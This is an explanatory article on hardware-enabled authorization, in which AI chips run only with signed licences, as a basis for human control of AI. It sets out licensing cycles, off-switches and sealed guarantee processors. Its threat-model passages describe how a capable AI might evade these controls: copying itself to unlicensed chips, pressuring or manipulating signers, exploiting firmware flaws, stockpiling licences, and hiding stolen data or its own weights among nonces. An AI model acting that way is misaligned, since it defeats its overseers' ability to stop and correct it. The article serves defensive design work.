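# Hardware-enabled authorization as a lasting basis for human control of AI

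## What would it mean for hardware to anchor human control of AI?

Hardware-enabled authorization is a proposed method of controlling artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips it runs on. Each chip works only while it holds valid permission from a designated authority, such as a national regulator or a group of states. If the authority withholds permission, the chip stops working, and so does any AI running on it. Researchers developed most of the designs to enforce export rules. Some of them now see the method as a possible basis for lasting human control of AI, but whether it could work is an open question, particularly for AI far more capable than the people overseeing it.

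An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and it does nothing until a machine carries out arithmetic on them. The leading models are trained and run in data centres containing thousands of AI accelerators (or AI chips), which are processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for this arithmetic. Accelerators are harder to copy and send abroad than software, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why governments might use them to govern AI: large clusters are easy to detect, people can be denied access to them, computing power is simple to measure, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre identifies two bottlenecks in that supply chain: one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC,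 manufactures the vast majority of those chips.

Whoever can stop the chips an AI runs on can stop the AI, but nobody can do this easily today. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that no single switch turns them all off. Two US politicians, Lieu and Moran, want the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a company to shut down an AI model after a loss of control, according to the German broadcaster DW. Such an order depends on the company being able and willing to carry it out. A chip that needs continuing permission to run would stop without the company's help if that permission were withdrawn.

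### Keys, signatures and the chain of trust

The iPhone already uses the basic technology to run only software that Apple has approved. Apple marks its approval with a digital signature. Signatures depend on a key pair, two matching numbers called the private key, which the owner keeps secret, and the public key, which the owner shares. The owner computes the signature, a short string of data, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message and came from the holder of the private key. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the message. Signatures are secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public key.

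Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how an iPhone checks signatures when it starts. The processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program written into the chip at the factory, which nobody can change afterwards. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check that Apple signed the next program, the bootloader, before loading it. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If the bootloader fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. Low-level software that starts and runs a device, such as a bootloader, is called firmware.

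The Boot ROM is the phone's root of trust. All the other security checks depend on it, so a flaw in it undermines them all, and nothing checks the Boot ROM itself. *Roots of trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines such parts as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions, and adds that they must be secure by design because the rest of the system trusts them.

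Attestation uses the same technique to let people verify a chip remotely. The chip gathers information about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs it with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a record of each chip's public key, so it can confirm that the report came from a genuine device. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, offers attestation for its GPUs as evidence that the hardware is authentic and is running NVIDIA's own firmware. According to NVIDIA documentation quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), the company's H100 accelerator also verifies its firmware before starting and blocks a return to older versions. Much of what hardware-enabled authorization needs is therefore already on the market.

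Once Apple has signed a version of a phone's operating system, the phone can start with that version indefinitely. A chip under hardware-enabled authorization would also need a licence, which is a signed permission to do a set amount of work or run for a set time. When the licence runs out, the chip's owner would have to get another from the signers, the people or bodies whose private keys can produce valid licences.

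### From export control to control of AI

The push to build licences into AI chips came from trade policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the rules proved hard to enforce. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and indicated that chips with such features might be exempt from the export restrictions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) and researchers at RAND proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip measures its own work and stops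 when it has used up its licence.

Petrie's April 2024 paper turned offline licensing into a design that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update within a year. He intended it to counter thieves, smugglers and developers without regulatory approval. He noted that regulators could also delay licences for chip owners in general if a new AI system showed very dangerous capabilities.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an earlier proposal, had already treated AI itself as the adversary. It called for "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a precise specification before allowing it. GPUs in data centres would not run an AI program without a certificate of safety, and factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the check. The paper is more a manifesto than a design, and Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that some of the components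 "don't yet exist". The idea of restraining AI through its chips is thus at least as old as the licensing designs, but most of the engineering detail comes from people concerned with smugglers and states.

The flexible-guarantee proposal of August 2024 was mainly concerned with states. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed sealing each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which they later named the guarantee processor. It would observe everything going in and out of the chip and could enforce rules on it. Any change to the rules would need signatures from a quorum, the minimum number of authorized parties who must act together. A chip that went without an update for, say, three months would stop working. A companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024),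 required that no technically viable method, even sophisticated physical tampering, could bypass the check without destroying the device. In the longer paper, however, Petrie and his co-authors admitted that they did not know what level of security was achievable.

They aimed to let rival governments trust each other's promises about AI. The group's full account the next year, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), listed loss of control among the gravest risks, but its remedy still depended on governments. States that could verify one another's restraint would feel less pressure to race, and so less pressure to build systems that nobody could control.

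Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made human control the purpose of the hardware. He wanted that control to be "meaningful" and guaranteed. People should stay closely involved in what a system does and keep key decisions for themselves. He also wanted a well-supported numerical estimate of the probability of failure wherever a system acts on its own. One of his tools is a licence for small amounts of computation. If the amounts are small enough, a model needs new signed permission almost continuously, and whoever governs it can turn it off by withholding the next signature.

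The engineering papers were slower to treat the AI itself as the adversary. Petrie (2025) opened *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* with the dangers of misuse, loss of control and the gradual disempowerment of humanity, but he tested his design against a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and, at the ambitious end, a nation state. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) observed that earlier proposals concentrate on people who should not have the chip and neglect the AI model running on it with full permission. Ordinary computer security assumes that an accountable human started every process, but an AI agent may pursue its own aims even when an honest person launched it, which makes it an insider threat.

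Ma and colleagues propose circuits that slow a chip down by restricting its access to memory. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100 GPU, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. They assume that the AI has broad powers over software, including the ability to run code and interact with the operating system, and that a human accomplice may have physical possession of the chip, but that neither can alter the chip's hardware. This last assumption is a reasonable starting point for computer architects, but whether hardware can contain a very capable AI depends in large part on whether it is true.

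### What an anchor has to do

For hardware to anchor human control, people would have to be able to rely on it after other safeguards had failed. It would therefore have to meet five requirements.

To anchor human control of AI, hardware must halt by default. A switch that needs an "off" command is useless if the command never arrives, and Petrie notes in his 2025 paper that there is no reliable way to send one to chips in unknown locations, behind shielding and with no internet connection. Chips that need fresh permission to keep running stop when none arrives. But a broken network or lost signing keys would also stop chips that are doing legitimate work.

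The hardware must resist the AI that it governs. CNAS warned in its December 2024 paper that commercial security hardware is not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A capable AI might not need such access if it could find a flaw in the firmware or persuade a technician to help. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the latest AI programmers could write the verification software for their devices, while other AIs, using at least as much computing power, looked for faults. This may be the only practical way to produce so much software, but AI would then be helping to build the system meant to control it.

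Humans must hold authority in practice as well as formally. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and thought that small groups with great power would be natural targets. Aguirre described a subtler failure, in which an AI's advice is so consistently good that humans end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". Requiring several signers protects against one of them being corrupted, but less so if they all rely on the same adviser. The signers themselves are also a danger, since whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has great power over other people. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that a global regime of this kind would have significant potential for abuse.

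Hardware-enforced licensing must cover enough of the world's AI-capable computing power, meaning that enough of it cannot run without a licence. Licensed chips do little to constrain an AI that can move to unlicensed ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if the hardware becomes too hard to track, and recommends keeping chips in a small number of large data centres. Better algorithms also make coverage harder. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, licensing would have to cover ever smaller collections of chips. Coverage would also start from a low base. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what is feasible, still lists hardware-enforced licensing among the measures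 that need research and development.

Finally, the arrangement must outlast changes of hardware and of government. Data centres replace their chips, and each new generation would have to include the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues accepted that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing some chips without the mechanism. Political support can disappear faster. The American executive order of 2023 that required AI developers to report on their computing was no longer in force by March 2025. Permanent human control would be what mathematicians call an absorbing state, a condition that a system never leaves once it has entered it. Extinction is the standard example, and human control would qualify only if no flaw, war, election or new invention could ever end it.

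Even hardware that met all five requirements would only control whether a computation runs, and perhaps how fast or on what terms. It would not give an AI good aims. Petrie and colleagues gave the example of an AI searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the chip cannot detect whether someone means to repair them or exploit them. An AI with bad aims would keep those aims while its licence was valid, and people would have to recognise the danger before they had any reason to withhold the next licence.

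### Three levels of adversary

The requirements are more demanding for some AIs than for others, and three levels of AI need separate treatment. At each level, the AI may act alone or through people, who may or may not know whom they are helping.

The lowest level is that of today's models, and it is already high. Companies let AI agents run commands and change files on the computers that host them. The Future of Life Institute has highlighted a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The evaluators estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours.

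AI equal to the best human experts in every field would be a more serious opponent. Tegmark and Omohundro thought such a system could probably hack computers and break codes as well as the best human hackers. The nearest human comparison is the nation state in Petrie's 2025 threat model, which may help make the chips, know secret weaknesses in the cryptography and own the tools for delicate physical attacks. If a design could defeat such a state, that is some evidence that it could also defeat AI at this level, but it is weaker evidence if the AI is also working inside the data centre with permission to be there.

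Advocates of hardware control disagree about whether it could work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, and holds that control would be impossible whatever formal authority the person had. He wants hardware limits to stop anyone from building such a system, starting with caps of 10^27 total arithmetic operations behind any model's output and 10^20 per second while it runs. Tegmark and Omohundro reply in effect that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible, so hardware with the right mathematical guarantees could contain one. If Aguirre is right, the hardware has to restrain AI and the people who might build superintelligence before it exists, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's hope requires the hardware to keep working afterwards.

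## How does a chip refuse to run without a signed licence?

A chip that needs a licence starts up locked and unlocks only after checking a signed message. Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches describes this exchange in the most detail. In his design, small circuits called security blocks check the message, and each one withholds an essential function of the chip until it receives a licence.

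### The licensing cycle

Each security block keeps a number called the usage allowance, which is zero at power-on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip sends the nonce to the signers, probably through the chip's owner. If the signers approve, they sign a licence for that nonce with their private key and send it back. The block then checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry. If the signature matches both the key and the nonce, the block adds a set amount to the allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function. The chip cannot compute correctly again until another licence arrives.

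The nonce stops a licence from being reused. A licence is a string of data, so the chip's owner, or an AI with access to the owner's files, can save it and send it again. Without a nonce, one licence could unlock the chip for ever. The block rejects an old licence because its nonce doesn't match the block's latest request.

Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the data centre's network, the owner's computers and the small on-chip processor that collects the nonces. An AI that had taken over all of them could not produce a licence, because it would not have the private key. It could stop a licence from arriving, but the block would then halt.

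The cycle limits how much work a chip can do, and only indirectly limits when it can do it. The allowance falls with each operation and stays unchanged while the chip is idle, so an AI could keep some licensed chips unused and start them long after signing had stopped. Petrie's rules also set no ceiling on the allowance, so an owner who obtained several licences in a row could build up a reserve unless the signers limited how many each chip received. Enforcing such a limit is awkward with random nonces because they do not identify the chip they came from. Petrie describes a variant in which the nonce combines the block's identity number with a counter, which would let signers see how many licences each block had received.

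*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) measures a licence in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks running time. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is about six to twelve days of continuous running at a typical speed of one to two billion cycles a second. Slowing the clock would stretch the licence over more days, but the chip would do no more work in total. A licence with a true expiry date would need a clock that the owner could not alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for its more elaborate device.

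The allowance starts from zero at every power-on, so a power cut erases whatever was left of it. This would inconvenience owners, but it would also give the authorities a quick way to stop a data centre they can reach. They could withhold new licences and briefly cut the power, and the chips could not resume.

### Why silence has to mean "stop"

Petrie calls this arrangement a deadman's switch, after the pedal or handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. With most emergency stops, the machine instead runs until somebody sends a signal. According to *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials using this kind of stop on an AI would first need to know where the incident was coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controlled that intervention,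 and how to contact them. A mistake or delay at any of these steps leaves the AI running. Even a correct order cannot reach a chip that is shielded or offline.

Under licensing, the same failures stop the chip, because a chip that cannot receive an "off" signal cannot receive a licence either. The signers do not have to find it. An AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to cut a line that could carry an "off" signal, but if it depended on licences, it would have to keep the line open and get a signature.

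*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, shows how hard it is to get an "off" signal past an AI. Forzani's circuit watches the data that a GPU writes to memory and slows or disables the chip when it detects a 64-byte trigger. It checks the trigger with a secret key stored on the chip, and a counter prevents anyone from replaying an old trigger. The AI may control the software that would normally deliver the trigger, so Forzani hides it in sentences meant to look ordinary. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers when processing it, and those numbers carry the trigger. But statistical tests could pick out the sentences as odd, and the program that decoded them left a recognisable pattern of activity. Even if the disguise were perfect, someone would still need a way to feed the sentences to the model.

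An "off" signal can work much faster than an expiring licence, though. NVIDIA's Sentry, introduced in 2026, monitors AI agents from a separate processor. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, it can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA (2026) describes this as containment from an isolated hardware layer. But an agent keeps running if it does harm without crossing a boundary, or if Sentry misses the violation. A data centre could sensibly use both methods, with a monitor like Sentry for speed and licences in case the monitor fails.

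### Licensing through firmware

The quickest way to introduce licences would be to change the firmware on existing chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, gives a number of clock cycles and carries a serial number. When the chip starts, it verifies its own firmware and then searches its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher serial number than any it has used before, gives a reasonable number of cycles and has a valid signature from the regulator. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its meter and starts work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence.

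The serial number serves as a nonce, but it doesn't require the chip to request each licence at the time of use. The chip can therefore store several licences in advance, which Petrie suggests doing to avoid interruptions. In an emergency, an owner with stored licences could keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. As a remedy, Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

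The design needs two hardware features. The chip must verify its firmware and block a return to older versions, or the owner could load a version without the licence check. It must also have permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, to hold its identity and a record of used licences. A chip short of such memory could instead send the regulator a request containing random data each time it started, much as the security blocks do. Petrie rates three other features as useful but less important: attestation, several independent meters whose readings can be compared, and packaging that shows signs of tampering. He concluded from NVIDIA's documents that the H100 accelerator had both essential features, though he could not tell from them how much secure memory was free.

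How quickly a regulator could stop a chip depends partly on how much memory the chip has free for recording used licences. The safest place to record them is in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to cover about 18 days for the fuses to last five years. The last chips might then keep running for more than two weeks after the regulator stopped signing licences.

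Petrie allowed a year for deployment and estimated that, within that time, a company could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He estimated that dedicated hardware would take two to four years. He thought the change was probably simpler than one NVIDIA made in 2021 to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, because a licensed chip does not have to tell one kind of work from another. A year later, Petrie and Aarne still presented firmware licences as a relatively simple option, but added that outside auditors might find it hard to confirm what the firmware on a proprietary chip was doing.

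A single failure can defeat the entire firmware design. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key, or persuaded an employee to use it, could therefore substitute a different regulator's key or remove the licence check. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. The memory, the meter, the halting routine and every past release of the firmware are further points of failure. If a release has a flaw, owners of chips that were never updated beyond that release can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

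Petrie was somewhat reassured that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That difficulty is a reasonable defence against smugglers, but a weaker one against an AI already running in the data centre. Once found, a software flaw takes almost no effort to exploit again and could unlock every chip with the same firmware.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

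Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of independent ones, made by security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a small but necessary function. One might control part of the circuitry for addition, and another a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If some of these functions stop, the results of the whole computation are wrong. An attacker usually needs only one success to defeat a computer system's defences, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Even if the blocks fit on the chip, a capable AI might be able to do this.

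The blocks are small enough to fit easily on a chip. The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block, and engineers have built compact versions with under 9,000 logic gates, the simple circuits from which chips are made. At four transistors a gate, that is about 36,000 transistors. The random number generator can take as few as 70 more, and Petrie rounds the total to 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

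Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, whose survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026, thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors is tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against eavesdropping and deliberate electrical faults takes space, power and design effort, and 40,000 transistors leave little room for it. The objection is fair, but making each block larger would solve much of the problem. If a hardened block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 5 per cent of an H100, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 per cent.

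Reliability may be a bigger problem than size, because the redundancy that hinders an attacker also gives an honest user's chip more ways to fail. Suppose a block wrongly fails to renew its licence once in every billion attempts. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have a failed block in one renewal out of 100,000, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would on average have one faulty chip at every renewal. Blocks could retry after a temporary failure, but a permanent defect might make a chip useless. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could stop legitimate work, and says that chip designers already manage the same risk in the many other components they use.

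The nonces are very unlikely to repeat. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The chance that a new one matches a nonce from an earlier licence is the number of past licences divided by that figure. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences. His paper gives 36 trillion, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because the chance of a match is roughly 1 in 10^26 with the smaller number and 1 in 10^25 with the larger.

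An attacker could also watch for a match between any two nonces in the world, which is more likely than a match with one particular nonce. Among 36 trillion nonces, the chance of any repeat is about two in a trillion, and the attacker would gain only one free licence for one block. All this assumes that the nonces are random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that an attacker who influenced one of them could not control the result. The variant with a counter doesn't rely on randomness, but each block would need about 2,000 one-time fuses to record daily licences for five years.

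The two designs also differ in how they store the signers' public key. The firmware design keeps it in firmware, which can be updated, so a regulator whose private key leaked could ask the manufacturer to distribute a new public key. In the embedded design the public key is part of the circuit, and no software can alter it, not even an AI with full control of the chip's firmware. But if someone steals the matching private key, the signers cannot replace the public key on chips already in use, and if they lose the private key with no backup, the chips stop for good. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips.

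### How long should a licence last?

When licences stop arriving, a chip cannot tell whether the network has failed or the signers have refused, so any reserve that keeps it running through a network failure will also keep an AI running after a refusal. If a data centre has to survive a three-day network failure, every chip in it must always hold at least three days' allowance, and an AI on those chips will be able to run for at least three days after the signers stop. Better engineering can make network failures shorter and rarer, but it cannot enable a chip to tell a failure from a refusal.

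Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would allow time to repair the connection or to send nonces and licences by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. His priority was to keep legitimate chips running. Thieves might be able to use stolen chips for a few more days, but this matters little because the chips soon become worthless anyway.

A capable AI could do a lot in the days before its licence expires. Evaluators estimate that the simulated network attack Claude Mythos completed would take humans less than a day, so even an AI working at human speed could carry it out on a one-day licence. An AI that expected to lose its permission might use the remaining time to copy itself to unlicensed machines or put pressure on the signers. The delay also starts only after people notice that something is wrong and decide to stop signing.

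Licences that last for minutes would leave an AI little time to act before they expired, but every brief network fault would shut chips down. Anyone able to disrupt the signers' connection, including an AI, could also halt hospitals and banks that depended on licensed chips. After a few such incidents, the signers would probably face pressure to issue longer licences.

Short licences also require many more signatures. The table uses Petrie's assumption of 1,000 blocks per chip, each with its own licence, and supposes that blocks renew only when their licences run out. Each nonce is 16 bytes.

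| Length of licence | Signatures per second for a million chips | Nonces sent each day from a data centre with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 million | 2,300 gigabytes |
| 1 hour | 280,000 | 38 gigabytes |
| 12 hours | 23,000 | 3.2 gigabytes |
| 3 days | 3,900 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 30 days | 390 | 0.05 gigabytes |

With 10,000 blocks per chip, all these figures would be ten times as large. The signers could reduce the load by signing many nonces together, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that its own nonce was in the bundle.

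No human could read requests at any of these rates, even with licences that last a month. Computers would have to sign them automatically, following rules set by people. This weakens the principle that silence means "stop". The chips would halt without signatures, but the signing computer would go on producing them until somebody intervened. To restore the principle, the signing computer would have to stop unless people regularly renewed its authority. After the last renewal, an AI might still keep running for the length of both permissions combined. If each lasted 12 hours, that would be a day, because the signing computer could issue a licence just before its own authority expired.

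The nonces also create a security problem. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of them at a time, and says this may worry operators of data centres that have no outside connection. Because random numbers look just like encrypted data, an AI that controlled the software for collecting nonces could hide stolen information among them, perhaps including parts of its own model. Inspectors could count the nonces to check for extras, and any false nonce that replaced a real one would leave a block without its licence. But more frequent renewals would send more data out of the building and make it harder to check.

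*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open the size of licences. It also describes a softer penalty, in which a chip without a licence slows down but does not stop. In one scheme from RAND, as Ansari recounts, chips would fall to 1 per cent of normal performance. Essential services might survive at that speed, but so might an AI, since 100,000 chips at 1 per cent can do as much work as 1,000 at full speed.

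Another option is to put a signing computer inside each data centre. Licences could then be very short without depending on outside networks, but a private key would be in the same building as the AI it was meant to restrain. For the largest AI data centres, licences lasting a few hours seem a better compromise than licences lasting days. These sites can afford several independent connections and round-the-clock staff, and they are where a dangerous AI is most likely to be running. Hospitals and small businesses could have longer licences, provided the signers could tell which chips were doing which work.

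### How close are the designs to working?

Ansari's survey rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Embedded off-switches like Petrie's, hardware-enforced licensing, and meters that count a chip's operations are all rated "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Licensing that builds on the security features of existing chips, as the firmware design does, is "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari rates it "requires R&D" if it has to withstand determined attackers. Ansari based the ratings on published papers, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious view where the papers disagreed.

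Two of the lower ratings matter especially for human control. Ansari calls it speculative to require several parties to sign before a training run can start, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one signer fails to respond. Switching off chips remotely is a research problem technically but speculative politically, because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to disable their computers.

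Ansari's survey recommends adapting the performance counters already on AI chips for domestic regulation, where data centres cooperate, and using a sealed guarantee processor for international agreements. It does not favour embedded security blocks because they are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective barrier. That weakness matters most when the attacker has the chip in a laboratory. An AI inside a data centre is more likely to attack through software, and the blocks resist this better than the existing counters do. Software cannot rewrite a security block, but the counters are accessible through firmware because engineers designed them for finding faults.

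Some pieces of the technology exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licences to unlock extra features of a processor. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware controlled by licences, but only for optional features and with customers who have little reason to attack their own machines. Forzani's thesis, also from April 2026, comes closer to testing control of AI. Forzani wrote the kill switch in the code from which engineers generate circuits, and confirmed for two small GPU designs that it accepted genuine triggers and rejected replayed ones. It added less than a millionth to the area of a GPU and took about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a millionth of a second, to check a trigger. Licensing needs the same two abilities, but Forzani's switch stops the chip only when ordered to, and Forzani did not test it on a manufactured chip. There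 still seems to be no public demonstration of the whole licensing cycle on an AI accelerator.

Even after a successful demonstration, deployment would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation of chips is no longer useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted their own hardware ready by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres.

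Either design would need chipmakers' cooperation, because embedded blocks have to be part of the chip's layout and only the manufacturer can sign new firmware. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA does not object to software that users control.

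NVIDIA has since accepted some compulsory oversight. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress over smuggling, it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Such a register would help signers decide which chips should receive licences, but the announcement included no means of stopping a chip.

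## Can the hardware tell what people are approving?

The licences in Petrie's off-switch design let a chip perform a set number of operations, whatever those operations are for. Training a model, running a chatbot and simulating the weather all rely on much the same arithmetic, so a licence for one also works for the others. To approve anything more specific, people need hardware that can check what a chip is doing and stop it if it does something they haven't approved.

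### What a signature could cover

Chip time is the broadest thing that people can approve. They could also approve the size of a cluster, meaning how many chips can work closely together. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange gradients, or corrections to the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's questions and answers, but not gradients. New training methods are weakening this limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limit also does little to stop people from running a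 finished model. Running one efficiently takes between a few dozen and a few hundred well-connected chips, so a pod too isolated to help train a dangerous AI might still be able to run it.

A narrower approval would cover a named workload, meaning one program running on specified data and chips. The signers would sign a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

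Approving a named model would let people use it freely but keep other models off the chip. Scher and Thiergart's example is "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server", where inference means running a finished model. An international authority would issue the exact code, and the chips would run only code it had approved. Petrie and colleagues consider making some of these approvals irrevocable, so that users of popular models would not need a licence. They warn that a model's full danger may become clear only long after its release. By then, the irrevocable approval would have left people without this means of switching it off.

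The narrowest approval would cover a single action by an AI agent, such as sending a payment or changing a password. An agent acts by sending commands to other machines, and hardware could in principle hold each command until somebody signed it. There seems to be no published design for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing, a certificate in which a chip attests that a specific model produced a specific output from specific inputs. The certificate would show which model produced a command, but not whether anyone had approved it. People also could not review every command. If 10,000 agents each issued one every ten seconds, the signers would receive 1,000 requests a second. They would have to review only the important ones, and the system would first need a way to recognise those.

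### A second processor in a sealed box

The most developed proposal for checking what a chip does is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which seals a guarantee processor in with the AI chip. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The guarantee processor can then block a job as well as record it. It can also treat the AI chip as a black box, so inspectors need to understand and trust only the guarantee processor, which is much simpler than the AI chip and could have a public design.

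The guarantee processor could read the instructions sent to the chip and the data exchanged with other chips. It could also inspect the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), check the chip's own operation counts, and measure the power it uses. To disguise a job, an attacker would have to falsify all of this evidence consistently.

The closer the processor is to the chip's core, the more it can check and the faster it has to work. An NVIDIA H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting network traffic would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for traffic between neighbouring chips and 11 per cent for memory traffic. They favour starting with the network card, because other companies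 can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. A processor there would handle network traffic directly, but it would have to read the chip's memory through other components, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings.

The enclosure protects this arrangement from physical interference. One design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties and sets off the tamper response. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the device. The response erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key used for attestation, so the device can no longer pass as an approved machine. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

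Even after the keys are erased, an attacker who removed the guarantee processor might still be able to use the bare AI chip, so the tamper response may have to destroy the chip too. Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging capacitors through the chip, permanently altering thousands of tiny switches in it, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. A cheaper enclosure would only show that someone had opened it. That might be enough for a treaty, where the threat of discovery could deter a government, but an AI could do a great deal of harm before the next inspection.

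An enclosure for an AI chip is hard to build because the chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the walls. A box around a whole rack would be easier to make, but it would need opening more often for repairs, and breaking into it would expose many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne think nation states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

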